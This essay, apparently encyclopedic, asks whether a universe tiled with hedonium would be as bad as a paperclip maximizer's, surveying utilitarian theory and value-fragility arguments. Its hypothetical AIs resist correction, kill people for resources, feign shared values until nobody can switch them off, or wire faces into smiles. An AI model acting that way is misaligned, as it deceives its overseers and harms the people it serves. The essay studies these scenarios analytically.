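# Hedonium and paperclips: would a universe of uniform bliss be as bad as a paperclip maximizer's?

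## What hedonium is and what the comparison with paperclips claims

Hedonium is an imagined form of matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy or computation. A paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In both scenarios, an advanced civilisation, or the machines that outlast it, might fill all reachable space with copies of one small pattern, which is called tiling. Some classical utilitarians think a universe tiled with hedonium would be the best possible outcome. Critics, many of them in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), think it would be a disaster, and some say it would be worth no more than a universe tiled with paperclips.

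### The two futures

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an intellect far beyond the best human brains could have almost any goal, including a completely arbitrary one. In his example, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a machine's goal system, and the machine ends up with the goal of making paperclips. It resists every attempt to correct it, since a change of goal would mean fewer paperclips, and it turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. People die because the machine has a use for the resources that keep them alive, not because it bears them any malice.

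Paperclips suit the example because nobody cares much about them. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the goal as something humans "would consider almost worthless". The entry credits the first mention to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research. Its new title reflects his later explanation that the intended lesson was about an AI whose internal processes settle on an arbitrary goal that nobody gave it. The two versions differ in how the AI gets its goal, but the resulting universe is worth the same in both.

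Bostrom's paper also warns of a subtler danger, which he calls a "false utopia". A superintelligence might bring about a future that people today would welcome but that has permanently lost something human beings need to flourish. Critics of hedonium consider it an example.

The word "hedonium" comes from Carl Shulman's blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Shulman started from "computronium", matter organised for the most computing power, and called it hedonium when optimised for pleasure and "dolorium" when optimised for pain. "Utilitronium" is an older and broader word. The idea was already appearing in LessWrong comments when an editor created the site's page on it in 2010. Utilitronium is matter optimised for whatever one takes to be valuable, so a paperclip maximizer's utilitronium is paperclips, according to the Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium*. The same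 entry says that no uniform matter would be best for more complex values, which is most of the critics' argument. "Orgasmium" is the informal word for hedonium and was once a title of the Alignment Forum's *Hedonium*.

Hedonium could be little more than a reward circuit running at full strength, rather than a crowd of very happy people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might use fewer resources to produce pleasure. It would leave out any mental faculty that pleasure does not require, perhaps including memory, sensory perception, executive function and language. It might also simulate minds coarsely, look up stored answers instead of repeating computations, or have many minds share most of their machinery.

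### From the greatest total to all available matter

Classical utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, whoever feels it. On this view, only pleasure and pain count, so a mind without memory or language is as valuable as one with them if it feels as good. Whose pleasure it is makes no difference, so existing people have no special claim to the matter they are made of. Because only the total counts, creating a new happy mind is as good as adding the same amount of pleasure to an existing one.

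The doctrine is much older than the idea of converting galaxies. The philosopher David Pearce observes in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) that its founders wrote for legislators, whom nobody expected to redesign matter. Pearce thinks that, given mature technology, a duty to convert the world into utilitronium may be a "disguised implication" of the doctrine.

Shulman's post supplies the arithmetic. The Sun puts out many times more energy than goes into all life on Earth, and animal nervous systems use only part of that smaller amount. Efficient computers could run emulations of those nervous systems for far less energy, and software designed for nothing but pleasure would do better still. A hedonistic utilitarian can therefore approximate the value of colonising the galaxy as

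(expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D),

where H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D is the pain that dolorium yields per joule. Human and animal life is too small a term to affect the answer. Shulman's default assumption is that H equals D, in which case the total comes out positive as long as the future holds moderately more hedonium than dolorium. One commenter on the post objected that pain seems much easier to induce than pleasure. Shulman replied that this is a fact about evolved creatures, which artificial minds need not copy.

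That explains why hedonium would dominate the sum, but not why it should be the same hedonium everywhere. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill explain this in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future. Classical utilitarianism is a linear view, meaning that achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used, and each parcel of resources adds its value independently of the rest. The arrangement that does best in one parcel therefore does best in every similar parcel, and the ideal plan is to copy it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open what the arrangement is. It might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A hedonist has reason to expect the latter. On this view, even an ideal society that kept to the Milky Way would achieve only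 a twenty-billionth of the possible value, because some 20 billion galaxies lie within reach.

This does not imply that utilitarians should start making hedonium now. Pearce thinks that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians must work for "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", meaning minds that still perceive and think, and whose feelings vary but always stay pleasant. The argument for hedonium also rests on empirical guesses, chiefly that digital minds can feel pleasure and that simple ones can feel as much of it as complex ones.

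### Three theories of what makes a life go well

How good or bad a hedonium universe would be depends first on what is good for a person. Philosophers' three main answers are pleasure, satisfied desires and objective goods. Forethought notes that these answers currently have much the same practical implications, because money, health and education tend to promote all three together. A civilisation able to design minds from scratch could supply any one of them without the others.

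Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life good or bad for the one who lives it. In his encyclopedia entry *Hedonism*, Chris Heathwood stresses that this includes the pleasures of reading a novel or helping a friend as much as those of chocolate and sex. A hedonist values the friend too, but as a source of pleasure. Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, which affects what hedonium could be. If pleasure is a single distinctive feeling, a machine might produce that feeling alone. If an experience is pleasant because its subject likes it, then hedonium has to contain something to like and a mind capable of liking it, so Bostrom's economising AI could leave out less.

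On the desire-satisfaction view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Few people want to become hedonium. The prospect of utilitronium "leaves almost everyone cold", as Pearce puts it, partly because the bliss that replaced them would not seem to be theirs. Yet a mind built to want nothing except its present state would do very well by this standard. A utilitarian who cared about satisfied desires could therefore also end up filling the universe with copies of one mind, perhaps the smallest one whose wants are easiest to satisfy. *Hedonium*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives preference satisfaction as its example of a meaning of utilitronium other than hedonium.

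Objective list theorists hold that pleasure is good for people in itself, and that so are other things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Hedonium has only the pleasure, but it can still have value on this view. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an "oyster-like life" that is barely conscious, only slightly more pleasant than painful, and goes on indefinitely. If its pleasures add up, its value eventually exceeds that of the best human life. McTaggart, who was not a hedonist, accepted this result. Heathwood remarks that the case challenges everyone, since any plausible theory gives some value to sensory pleasure, and enough of it will outweigh everything else on the list. To resist this conclusion, a list theorist has to say how goods combine, for instance that no quantity of pleasure can make up for missing friendship, or that pleasure is worth little without it.

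What is good for someone is also a separate question from what makes the world good. Heathwood cites W. D. Ross's comparison of two universes with the same totals of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought the first was clearly better. Someone who agrees could be a hedonist about well-being and still deny that the most pleasant universe must be the best.

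### What "as bad as paperclips" can mean

Neither future needs to contain any suffering, since paperclips feel nothing and hedonium feels only pleasure. "As bad as" therefore has to mean equally lacking in good. A universe of dolorium, matter that feels only suffering, would be far worse than either. People who compare hedonium with paperclips may still mean any of three claims.

The boldest reading of the comparison is that a hedonium universe and a paperclip universe are both worth nothing. On this reading, pleasure adds no value, at least in this form.

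The claim of lost value is that a hedonium universe has some worth, but only a small fraction of what was achievable. This is easily confused with the claim that it would be as bad as a universe of paperclips. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines galaxies tiled with the smallest brain that can feel pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this an "incomprehensible tragedy, relative to the more complex and diverse and happy future" that might have been. That judgement is comparative, and they present the scenario as the optimistic case, compared with a future in which stars power machines and nobody is happy about it. A few lines later, though, they use the word "wasteland", which suggests the stronger claim. Much of the argument for either claim relies on the fragility of value, the idea that losing one of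 several components of human value would destroy most of the worth of the future.

The claim that a hedonium maximizer would act like a paperclip maximizer concerns what it would do to those already alive. In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" being the paperclip maximizer), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two worries that people often conflate when they talk about an AI having the wrong values. The first is that the AI will kill everyone and take what belongs to them, and the second is that its values will lead civilisation to a future worth roughly nothing. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a law-abiding sect whose members wrong nobody by buying paperclips with their own money and stacking the boxes in their backyards, even though the hobby produces nothing of value.

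The claim of like conduct could be true even if hedonium were the best thing in the universe. Carlsmith argues that an all-powerful utilitarian would kill everyone for the same reason Clippy would, which is that human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms: "The utilitarians have paperclipper problems, too." It makes no difference to the victims how good the replacement is, and Carlsmith, who makes the claim, assumes that hedonium is happier stuff than paperclips. A hedonium maximizer that left humanity the Milky Way and converted everything else would largely avoid the complaint about conduct, but the other two claims would still apply to nearly everything it made.

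### A scale from extinction to the best future

The claims of no value and of lost value differ in degree, and Forethought provides a scale for comparing them. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and nothing morally valuable replaces it, scores 0. The best feasible future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A future in between has value *v* if it is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best future with probability *v* and extinction otherwise. The gamble's expected value is *v* × 1 + (1 − *v*) × 0 = *v*.

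Someone who gives a hedonium universe a value of 0.01 would regard guaranteed hedonium as equally good as a gamble with a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction. They should take the gamble if the chance of the best future is higher than 1%, and keep the hedonium if it is lower. Someone who claims that hedonium has no value gives it 0, so they must prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of bliss in every reachable galaxy. A classical utilitarian who believes that hedonium is the best feasible future gives it 1 and would not accept the gamble at any odds short of certainty.

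A paperclip universe scores 0 if the machine that runs it has no moral worth of its own. It is less clear whether a hedonium universe counts as extinction, because the definition depends on whether something morally valuable has replaced humanity, and the dispute is about whether hedonium is morally valuable.

The scale also shows why the two claims are easy to confuse. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, works through a case in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and a surviving future would be worth 0.1. Removing every risk to survival would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Raising the surviving futures to the best feasible level would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much, so on these numbers low-value survival is the larger loss. If hedonium is worth 0.01, it loses 0.99 relative to the best future, while paperclips lose 1. That difference hardly matters to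 someone who still hopes for the best future. But if hedonium and paperclips are the only options left, the difference of 0.01 is all the value that can still be saved.

The scale can't represent every view. It assumes, among other things, that for any future between the two endpoints, some probability makes the gamble an even trade. Suppose someone thinks hedonium is better than extinction because pleasure is worth something, but also thinks no amount of pleasure is worth giving up even the slightest chance of a world with love and knowledge. For that person, no probability above zero makes the trade even, and a probability of zero would make hedonium only as good as extinction, which they deny. They can rank hedonium above paperclips, but they can't use the scale to say how much better it is.

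## An AI told to make people happy

The critique of hedonium grew out of an argument about how to build a machine that would care about people. One researcher proposed training the machine to value human happiness. A critic replied that it might fill space with things that only looked like happiness, and also objected that it might produce real happiness and still ruin the future.

### Tiny smiling faces

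In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin-Madison proposed giving future machines an innate love of all humans. He distrusted fixed rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots, because rules are ambiguous and he feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". A learning machine needs something to reward and discourage its behaviour, and Hibbard wanted to use human happiness for this. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into far more intelligent machines as their basic values.

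Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because the machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives them attention where they need it.

Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way. If it did, a superintelligence built around that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

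Hibbard replied by email in June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that no molecular picture would fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that the scenario contradicts itself, because its machine can control a galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats this objection and extends it to the paperclip maximizer.

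Yudkowsky replied a day after Hibbard's email that "The AI *is* the code". There is no wiser intelligence inside it that could reject a silly goal. While the AI is weak, it cannot make molecular faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, a few frowning programmers count for very little against a vast number of smiley faces.

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the fullest version of the argument. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept of "smile" sorts each picture into "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining concepts, and no realistic number of examples comes close to leaving only one. If the training set has three smiles marked "yes", and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked "no", a concept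 that includes molecular smiley faces fits the labels exactly as well as one that excludes them. The concept the AI learns depends on how it generalises, and people find the right one obvious only because they already know what they want smiles for.

This answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction. A superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human face, but that does not help if either one satisfies its goal. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker as a prediction. It shows that the examples don't settle which goal the AI learns, but it gives little indication of how likely a given learning method is to produce a bad one.

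Hibbard had by then revised his design so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky thought the problem would recur in another form. The AI might now mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

Yudkowsky also considered an AI that learned exactly the right concept of a smile. It would behave well as long as pleasing people was its only way of getting smiles. With enough power, he wrote, it would tear off people's faces, fix them in permanent smiles and start making copies. One commenter thought that even the early good behaviour would mainly be a way to trick the programmers. If value is proportional to the number of smiles, the programmers' own smiles are a trivial part of what the AI could eventually make.

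Hibbard later addressed this kind of failure in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which proposes that machines learn human values statistically and judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. An AI could then judge, from the perspective of people today, a future in which it had altered everyone to be easier to please. It could judge a future full of hedonium the same way, and few people today would choose that future. Hibbard hopes that people will use superintelligent machines to find meaning through science rather than to pursue what he calls a "hedonistic dead end".

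Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that "maximize paperclips" is just as vague as "make people happy". Staples might count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a simulated world. It is also unclear whether something is still a paperclip once all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, has been turned into more paperclips. The smiley faces are therefore evidence that goals are hard to state, and a hedonist can accept that without giving up hedonism.

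### From smiles to hedonium

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a goal like Hibbard's and tries a series of fixes. He calls the bad results "perverse instantiations", in which the AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions.

In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into constant beaming smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the motor cortex that controls them. Bostrom concludes that outward signs of satisfaction are unpromising as a goal, and next considers an AI told to make people happy. It implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. It could produce pleasure more efficiently by copying people's minds onto computers, giving the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, recording one ecstatic minute and replaying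 it without end. This meets the goal only if the copies count as "us".

Hedonium comes later in the book, when the AI's goal is no longer specific to humans. An AI whose final goal is hedonism values any pleasure, whoever feels it, and copied humans are a wasteful way to produce it. The AI therefore drops memory, perception, language and anything else that pleasure doesn't require.

Bostrom grants that the AI may know its programmers meant something else. But its goal is to make people happy, and what the programmers meant matters to it only as a means to that goal. For example, it might try to learn their real wishes so that it can pretend to share them until nobody can switch it off.

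Bostrom defines perverse instantiation as satisfying a goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who set it, so whether hedonium counts depends on what they intended. Programmers who wanted a pleasant life for their neighbours would be appalled by it, but classical utilitarians who had thought the matter through might have intended it.

Bostrom's sequence also depends on somebody being able to put happiness into code, which he considers very difficult. No programming language has a term for happiness, so a programmer would ultimately have to define it using mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Developers now also describe in ordinary prose how they want their models to behave. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, one such public document, lists several values and doesn't give a single quantity to maximize.

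Giving an AI several values helps with some of Bostrom's cases. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) considers PERMA, a psychological account of well-being that includes relationships, meaning and accomplishment as well as positive emotion. Neither paralysed faces nor electrodes would plausibly satisfy it. But the paper also warns that an AI told to make all people flourish could kill everyone, since nobody would then be failing to flourish.

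### Missing happiness and achieving only happiness

A galaxy of molecular smiley faces contains no happiness, and people whose faces the AI has wired into smiles may be in agony. In both cases the AI has pursued a sign of happiness rather than happiness itself, and a hedonist should be as horrified as anyone. Electrodes, however, give people real pleasure, and hedonium, if it works, contains more pleasure than anything else the AI could have made. Someone who still objects to hedonium has to argue that happiness was the wrong thing to ask for, or that it was not enough, rather than that the AI never learned what happiness is.

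In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing separates the puzzle of how to explain a concept such as happiness to a machine from the puzzle of which goal to give the machine once it understands. He assumes the first is solved and still rejects the goal "maximize human happiness". A machine could meet that goal by using electrodes to keep people in "vacuous, drooling euphoria". They would feel happy, but Prinzing doesn't consider that a life well lived.

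Prinzing proposes telling the AI to love humanity, as Hibbard had in 2001. By love he means being invested in people's well-being for their own sake. That presumably rules out converting people into something that produces happiness more efficiently, but not using electrodes to keep them euphoric. Prinzing notes that a loving AI would also need sensible views about what well-being consists of, and if hedonism is correct, permanent euphoria might be the most loving thing it could give people.

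So the objection to hedonium needs an argument that pleasure is not all that matters. Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) offers one. It begins with a conversation in which the futurist Greg Stock predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them, and each was surprised by the other's attitude.

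Some of the essay's arguments do not count against classical utilitarianism. Yudkowsky argues that if people acted only for happiness, it would be hard to explain how they care about others except as a source of warm feelings. This is a good objection to the theory that everyone seeks only their own happiness, but utilitarians value everyone's happiness. He also observes that an effect of an action need not be the main reason for it. Someone who takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post ends up in less pain, but may have had a more important reason for taking it. Likewise, the fact that discoveries bring joy does not show that joy is all anyone wants from them. This rebuts one common argument for hedonism but does not settle whether hedonism is true.

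The pills are a more useful example because they separate the joy of discovery from the discovery itself, two things that normally come together. Yudkowsky sees no value in a screensaver that produces beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever look, so on his view art needs someone to experience it. But joy in a discovery that never happened also seems to him to lack something, and he concludes that his moral intuition requires both the fact and the feeling "to grant full value". He says the same of love. It would disturb him if people fell in love with mindless simulated partners, even if they never found out. He also cares whether people achieved their happiness themselves or a hidden controller arranged it.

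The essay therefore supports the claim that value would be lost much better than the claim that hedonium is worth nothing. If full value requires both fact and feeling, a feeling alone might still have some value. Yudkowsky says that becoming a pleasure centre in a vat would waste humanity's potential, which again compares it with something better. To show that hedonium is no better than paperclips, he needs a further premise about how much the remaining goods are worth when one is missing. He argued for one in "Value is Fragile" in 2009.

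The pill is also an imperfect stand-in for hedonium. It gives people joy about a discovery that never happened, and part of what repels them may be the deception. Hedonium cannot be deceived because it has no beliefs. It lacks knowledge, love and achievement, but it does not contain counterfeits of them, so an objection to the pill's deception does not apply to hedonium.

### The hedonist's reply

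A hedonist can answer that only the smiley faces are a failure, because they contain no happiness and so nothing good. On this view, an AI that produced happiness and nothing else has done what it should, even if people dislike the result.

Toby defended the theory behind this reply in the comments on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He wrote that Yudkowsky had shown people want things besides happiness, but that whether anything else makes their lives go better is a separate question. Someone could, he argued, fight to avoid the pill and believe, without contradiction, that their life would go better if somebody slipped it into their drink.

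Toby gave several reasons for thinking hedonism true. Almost everything people want for themselves makes them happier, and they often find that they wouldn't want it if it didn't. He suspected that those who say they still would have failed to imagine the case with all the happiness removed. He also thought that nothing can improve a person's life without affecting their mental states, so an event they never learn of makes no difference to how well their life goes. He saw a problem with the rival view that a good life is one of satisfied preferences, because it would count a husband and wife who each want the other's life to go well twice as much as single people.

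Another commenter asked Toby about something very like hedonium, more than four years before Shulman's post gave it that name. The commenter wrote that the greatest sum of happiness might come from turning the universe into computers that endlessly rerun a simulation of one supremely happy person. Surely nobody wants that, the commenter said, and asked whether we should. On Toby's own distinction, the fact that nobody wants it doesn't show whether we should.

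The hedonist's case is strongest against people who value joyless achievement, because Toby's suspicion about failed imagination fits them well. It is a poor explanation for why people refuse the pill, because they are imagining plenty of happiness and still think something is missing. One commenter who agreed with Yudkowsky offered another possible explanation for their reluctance. People may recoil from any value that becomes too easy to satisfy, because art and science once helped their ancestors attract mates, and easy achievements impress nobody. If that is the source of the reluctance, it may be poor evidence about what is good. But evolution also produced pleasure, to steer animals towards food and mates, so dismissing the love of discovery because of its evolutionary origins could also undermine the hedonist's belief that pleasure is good.

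Separating what is good so sharply from what anyone wants also creates a problem. One reader asked Toby what use there is in a morality that does not move people. A hedonist can correctly reply that people often fail to want what is good for them. But that explanation is harder to believe for a good that nearly everyone would refuse after understanding exactly what it was.

Even a hedonist has reason to fear the AI Bostrom describes, because its hedonium could fail in the same way as the smiley faces. The AI takes any computational shortcut that preserves pleasure according to its own definition, and Bostrom worries that this definition might be wrong. Simulating minds coarsely, or looking up stored answers instead of computing them, might remove whatever makes a mind feel anything. Reward circuits would then run in every reachable galaxy without anyone feeling pleasure, and both a hedonist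 and a critic of hedonism would give that universe a value of 0.

Tiling makes such a mistake much worse because every copy has the same defect, whereas in a varied civilisation an error about which minds can feel might affect only some regions. A strict maximizer might take this risk knowingly. Suppose a shortcut yields 1,000 times as many minds from the same energy, and there is a 1% chance that these simpler minds feel as much pleasure as the originals and a 99% chance that they feel nothing. The expected pleasure is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 times what it would be without the shortcut. An AI that maximized expected pleasure would therefore take the shortcut, even though the most likely result would be a universe in which no one feels anything.

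## One best experience repeated for ever

Yudkowsky still needed a premise about how the things people value fit together. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals controlling it inherit human morality in detail. He would welcome even a galactic civilisation of beings who look nothing like people, pursue pleasures he can't imagine and live lives he could never understand. But he thinks such a civilisation will come about only if something with broadly human values steers towards it, and he expects a dull future otherwise.

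### Minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky's method is to imagine a mind with almost all human values and take one away.

He begins with boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind that lacked only this desire would find a single highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time, as far out into space as it could reach. Since the mind's taste is otherwise perfect, the experience might be superb, perhaps the best hour of friendship or discovery that anyone could have.

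Another mind lacks the idea that feelings should be about real things. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, though it has done none of these. It also falsely feels that every moment is new.

The last mind doesn't care about conscious experience, so it becomes a machine that makes genuine discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a machine is possible, but he thinks a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

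Removing boredom or the link to reality produces something like hedonium. A mind without boredom repeats the same experience for ever, and one without the link to reality has pleasant feelings cut off from everything they are normally about. Hedonium has both features. Removing consciousness instead produces a future with discoveries but no pleasure. A classical utilitarian would agree with Yudkowsky that this future is worthless.

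That agreement makes consciousness his most convincing example, but it is unusual because joy, love and friendship all need someone to feel them. A future without consciousness has therefore lost most of what people value, but one without boredom still has joy. So someone can accept that unconscious discovery is worth nothing and still think that endlessly repeated bliss is worth something.

Yudkowsky also states his conclusion at different strengths. "Almost nothing of worth" means that nearly all value is lost, but later in the same essay he writes that the future "becomes null", which means that no value is left. In *In Praise of Boredom*, an earlier essay in the series, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says only that losing one of them would lose "most of the expected value" of the future. On the scale that puts extinction at 0 and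 the best feasible future at 1, a future that lost most of its value could still score 0.4. His examples make it plausible that repeated bliss scores well below 1, but they don't show that it scores 0.

### Why a superintelligence might never get bored

Yudkowsky argues that many people wrongly expect any intelligent mind to tire of a single experience because they mistake a human trait for a universal one. Every agent has to divide its effort between exploring (looking for something better) and exploiting (using the best option it knows). Our ancestors evolved boredom, which made them explore. People now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control.

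A paperclip maximizer could explore without ever feeling bored. It would devote some resources to finding better ways of harvesting stars and making paperclips, and would use the best known method for everything else. Research would pay well early on, because each improvement would apply to almost all the paperclips it would ever make. Later discoveries would add less. Suppose a round of research uses up a fraction *c* of the remaining resources and raises the output from each remaining unit by a fraction *g*. The research is worth doing only if

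(1 − *c*)(1 + *g*) > 1.

Research that uses 1% of the remaining resources has to raise the output from the rest by slightly more than 1% to be worth doing. Once no line of research is expected to achieve a large enough gain, the machine stops looking for improvements and makes paperclips in the same way until it runs out of material.

A machine that maximized pleasure would follow the same rule. It might experiment with different feelings for a very long time, but it would eventually copy the best one it had found. Yudkowsky imagines aliens without human boredom who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, while unconscious machines search for a better game. He says the aliens might also "just collapse themselves into orgasmium".

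He accepts some repetition. He thinks nobody should get bored with breathing, with obeying the same laws of physics every day, or with thinking, which allows an immense variety of thoughts. He wants novelty at the levels in between, in activities that teach people something they didn't know. Changing the colour of a few pixels in a game doesn't count, so small variations between pieces of hedonium wouldn't satisfy him.

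The economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Plenty of people, he wrote, are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and when they want a new car, they want it for status rather than to learn something. One reader answered that even these people's lives change from year to year, and that they would find the monotony of a video game unbearable. Another reader contrasted people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who need each new *Final Fantasy*, and asked why the second group should get more energy because its fun takes more to produce. A third, a utilitarian, saw no reason not to become orgasmium after meeting other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

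Hanson's point weakens the claim that everyone cares about novelty as much as Yudkowsky does. It gives less support to the case for hedonium, because someone who plays the same game for years still has different races, opponents and conversations.

Other readers expected evolution to preserve boredom. One observed that spiders and sea urchins tolerate monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it. Animals with large brains and long lives have to keep learning, and so would artificial minds that competed in a changing world. On this view, Yudkowsky's dull future requires a single AI with no rivals. But exploring helps a competitor only while there are useful things left to find, and a civilisation with mature technology might have found nearly all of them. Yudkowsky thought that an evolved alien species was highly likely to have something like pleasure and pain, and moderately likely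 to share the human kind of boredom. If he is right, some alien species will have pleasure without boredom, and those are the most likely to end up as hedonium.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky never sets the argument out formally, and says that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his blog posts. It can be reconstructed from four premises:

1. Human values have many components, which no single quantity can capture.
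2. Some of these components are indispensable, meaning that if one is missing, no amount of the others makes up for it.
3. Human values are the right standard for judging the future.
4. Something will optimise the future hard for one goal, and will produce little or nothing of any component that the goal leaves out.

If the goal leaves out an indispensable component, it follows that the future will contain almost nothing of worth.

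The first premise, the complexity of value, assumes that people want some things besides pleasure for their own sake. A hedonist can accept this and still deny that those things make a life better.

Complexity doesn't entail fragility, because the loss from missing one good depends on how the goods combine. Suppose there are ten goods, and each can add at most a tenth of the value of the best future. If the best future is worth 1, a future with nine of the goods in full and none of the last is worth 0.9. But if a future is only as good as its scarcest good, or if the goods are multiplied together, the same future is worth 0.

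A value can also be fragile without being complex. A hedonist cares only about pleasure, but would still lose everything of value if the hedonium turned out to feel nothing.

Hedonium lacks nine of the ten goods, so in the additive example it is worth at most 0.1. That loses most of the possible value, but hedonium is still worth far more than paperclips. This result depends on the ceiling on what pleasure can contribute. If the ten goods simply add up and each grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, the best plan is to spend everything on whichever good yields the most value per unit of resources, which might well be pleasure. A person with many values could then recommend hedonium. To avoid this, they have to say either that more pleasure eventually stops adding much or that pleasure can't compensate for the lack of other goods.

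Yudkowsky supports the second premise mainly with his imagined minds, so his case for it depends on how readers react to them. He supports the third by arguing that any standard for improving on human morality would have to come from human brains.

The fourth premise is a prediction. The argument needs it to show that the future is in danger, but the comparison between hedonium and paperclips doesn't need it, because it assumes that both universes are already tiled. Objections to the premise can therefore show that hedonium is less likely, but not that it would be better or worse.

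### Whether anything would optimise that hard

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, doubts both that small errors in an AI's values would ruin everything and that an AI would suddenly take control. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, she notes that the usual examples of such errors leave out an entire value, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on pictures of faces also makes mistakes, but its images usually look very much like faces. Grace expects an AI that learned about human flourishing from many examples to come much closer to human values than a hand-written description would.

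One commenter replied that any maximizer would find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them. Grace's analogy is about typical faces, whereas a maximizer looks for whatever its model scores highest. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image classifier, they often get patterned noise. A model could therefore recognise ordinary happy lives reliably and still give its highest score to something dreadful.

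Grace's other doubt is about speed. If AI gradually becomes part of the world's institutions and people can keep modifying it, the outcome depends on how fast they correct its values relative to how fast its influence grows. Corporations and political processes already pursue aims that differ from most people's, but laws and social pressure keep them more or less in check. She thinks that by the time AI makes most decisions, its values might be good enough to produce a wonderful future, though not the best one imaginable.

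Her argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI with roughly human values would tile the universe by mistake. It doesn't defend hedonium, which is the kind of gross omission she thinks a learning system would avoid.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that a mind with a single goal couldn't be intelligent enough to take over the world. It would have to trace far too many consequences to judge every action by its effect on that goal. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, and the real world is much less orderly than chess. A paperclip maximizer trying to remove every obstacle would have to plan for hurricanes, termites and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how its precautions interact, because replacing wood with metal to stop termites creates a rust problem.

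Heylighen argues that living things avoid this difficulty because they have many partly conflicting values, which direct their attention to what is relevant and keep one another from going to extremes. Large language models have absorbed a similar mix of values from human writing, so he concludes that the "orthogonality thesis", which says that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, does not apply to them.

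The chess example also counts against Heylighen. Chess programs have a single goal and can't examine 10^88 sequences either, yet they beat every human player, because they search selectively and estimate how good a position is. He replies that such shortcuts usually work only in a particular domain. But a more general AI could learn many of them and use them all to pursue one final goal. His argument works against a machine that must calculate the perfect plan, but much less well against one that can act on a very good plan.

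Neither he nor Grace rules out hedonium that people choose. Classical utilitarians have the usual mixture of human values, yet some have concluded that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible.

### When the wrong values belong to other people

Yudkowsky's examples remove whole values, but many readers have taken a broader lesson from them. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), Carlsmith describes value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. His essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* applies this idea to humans.

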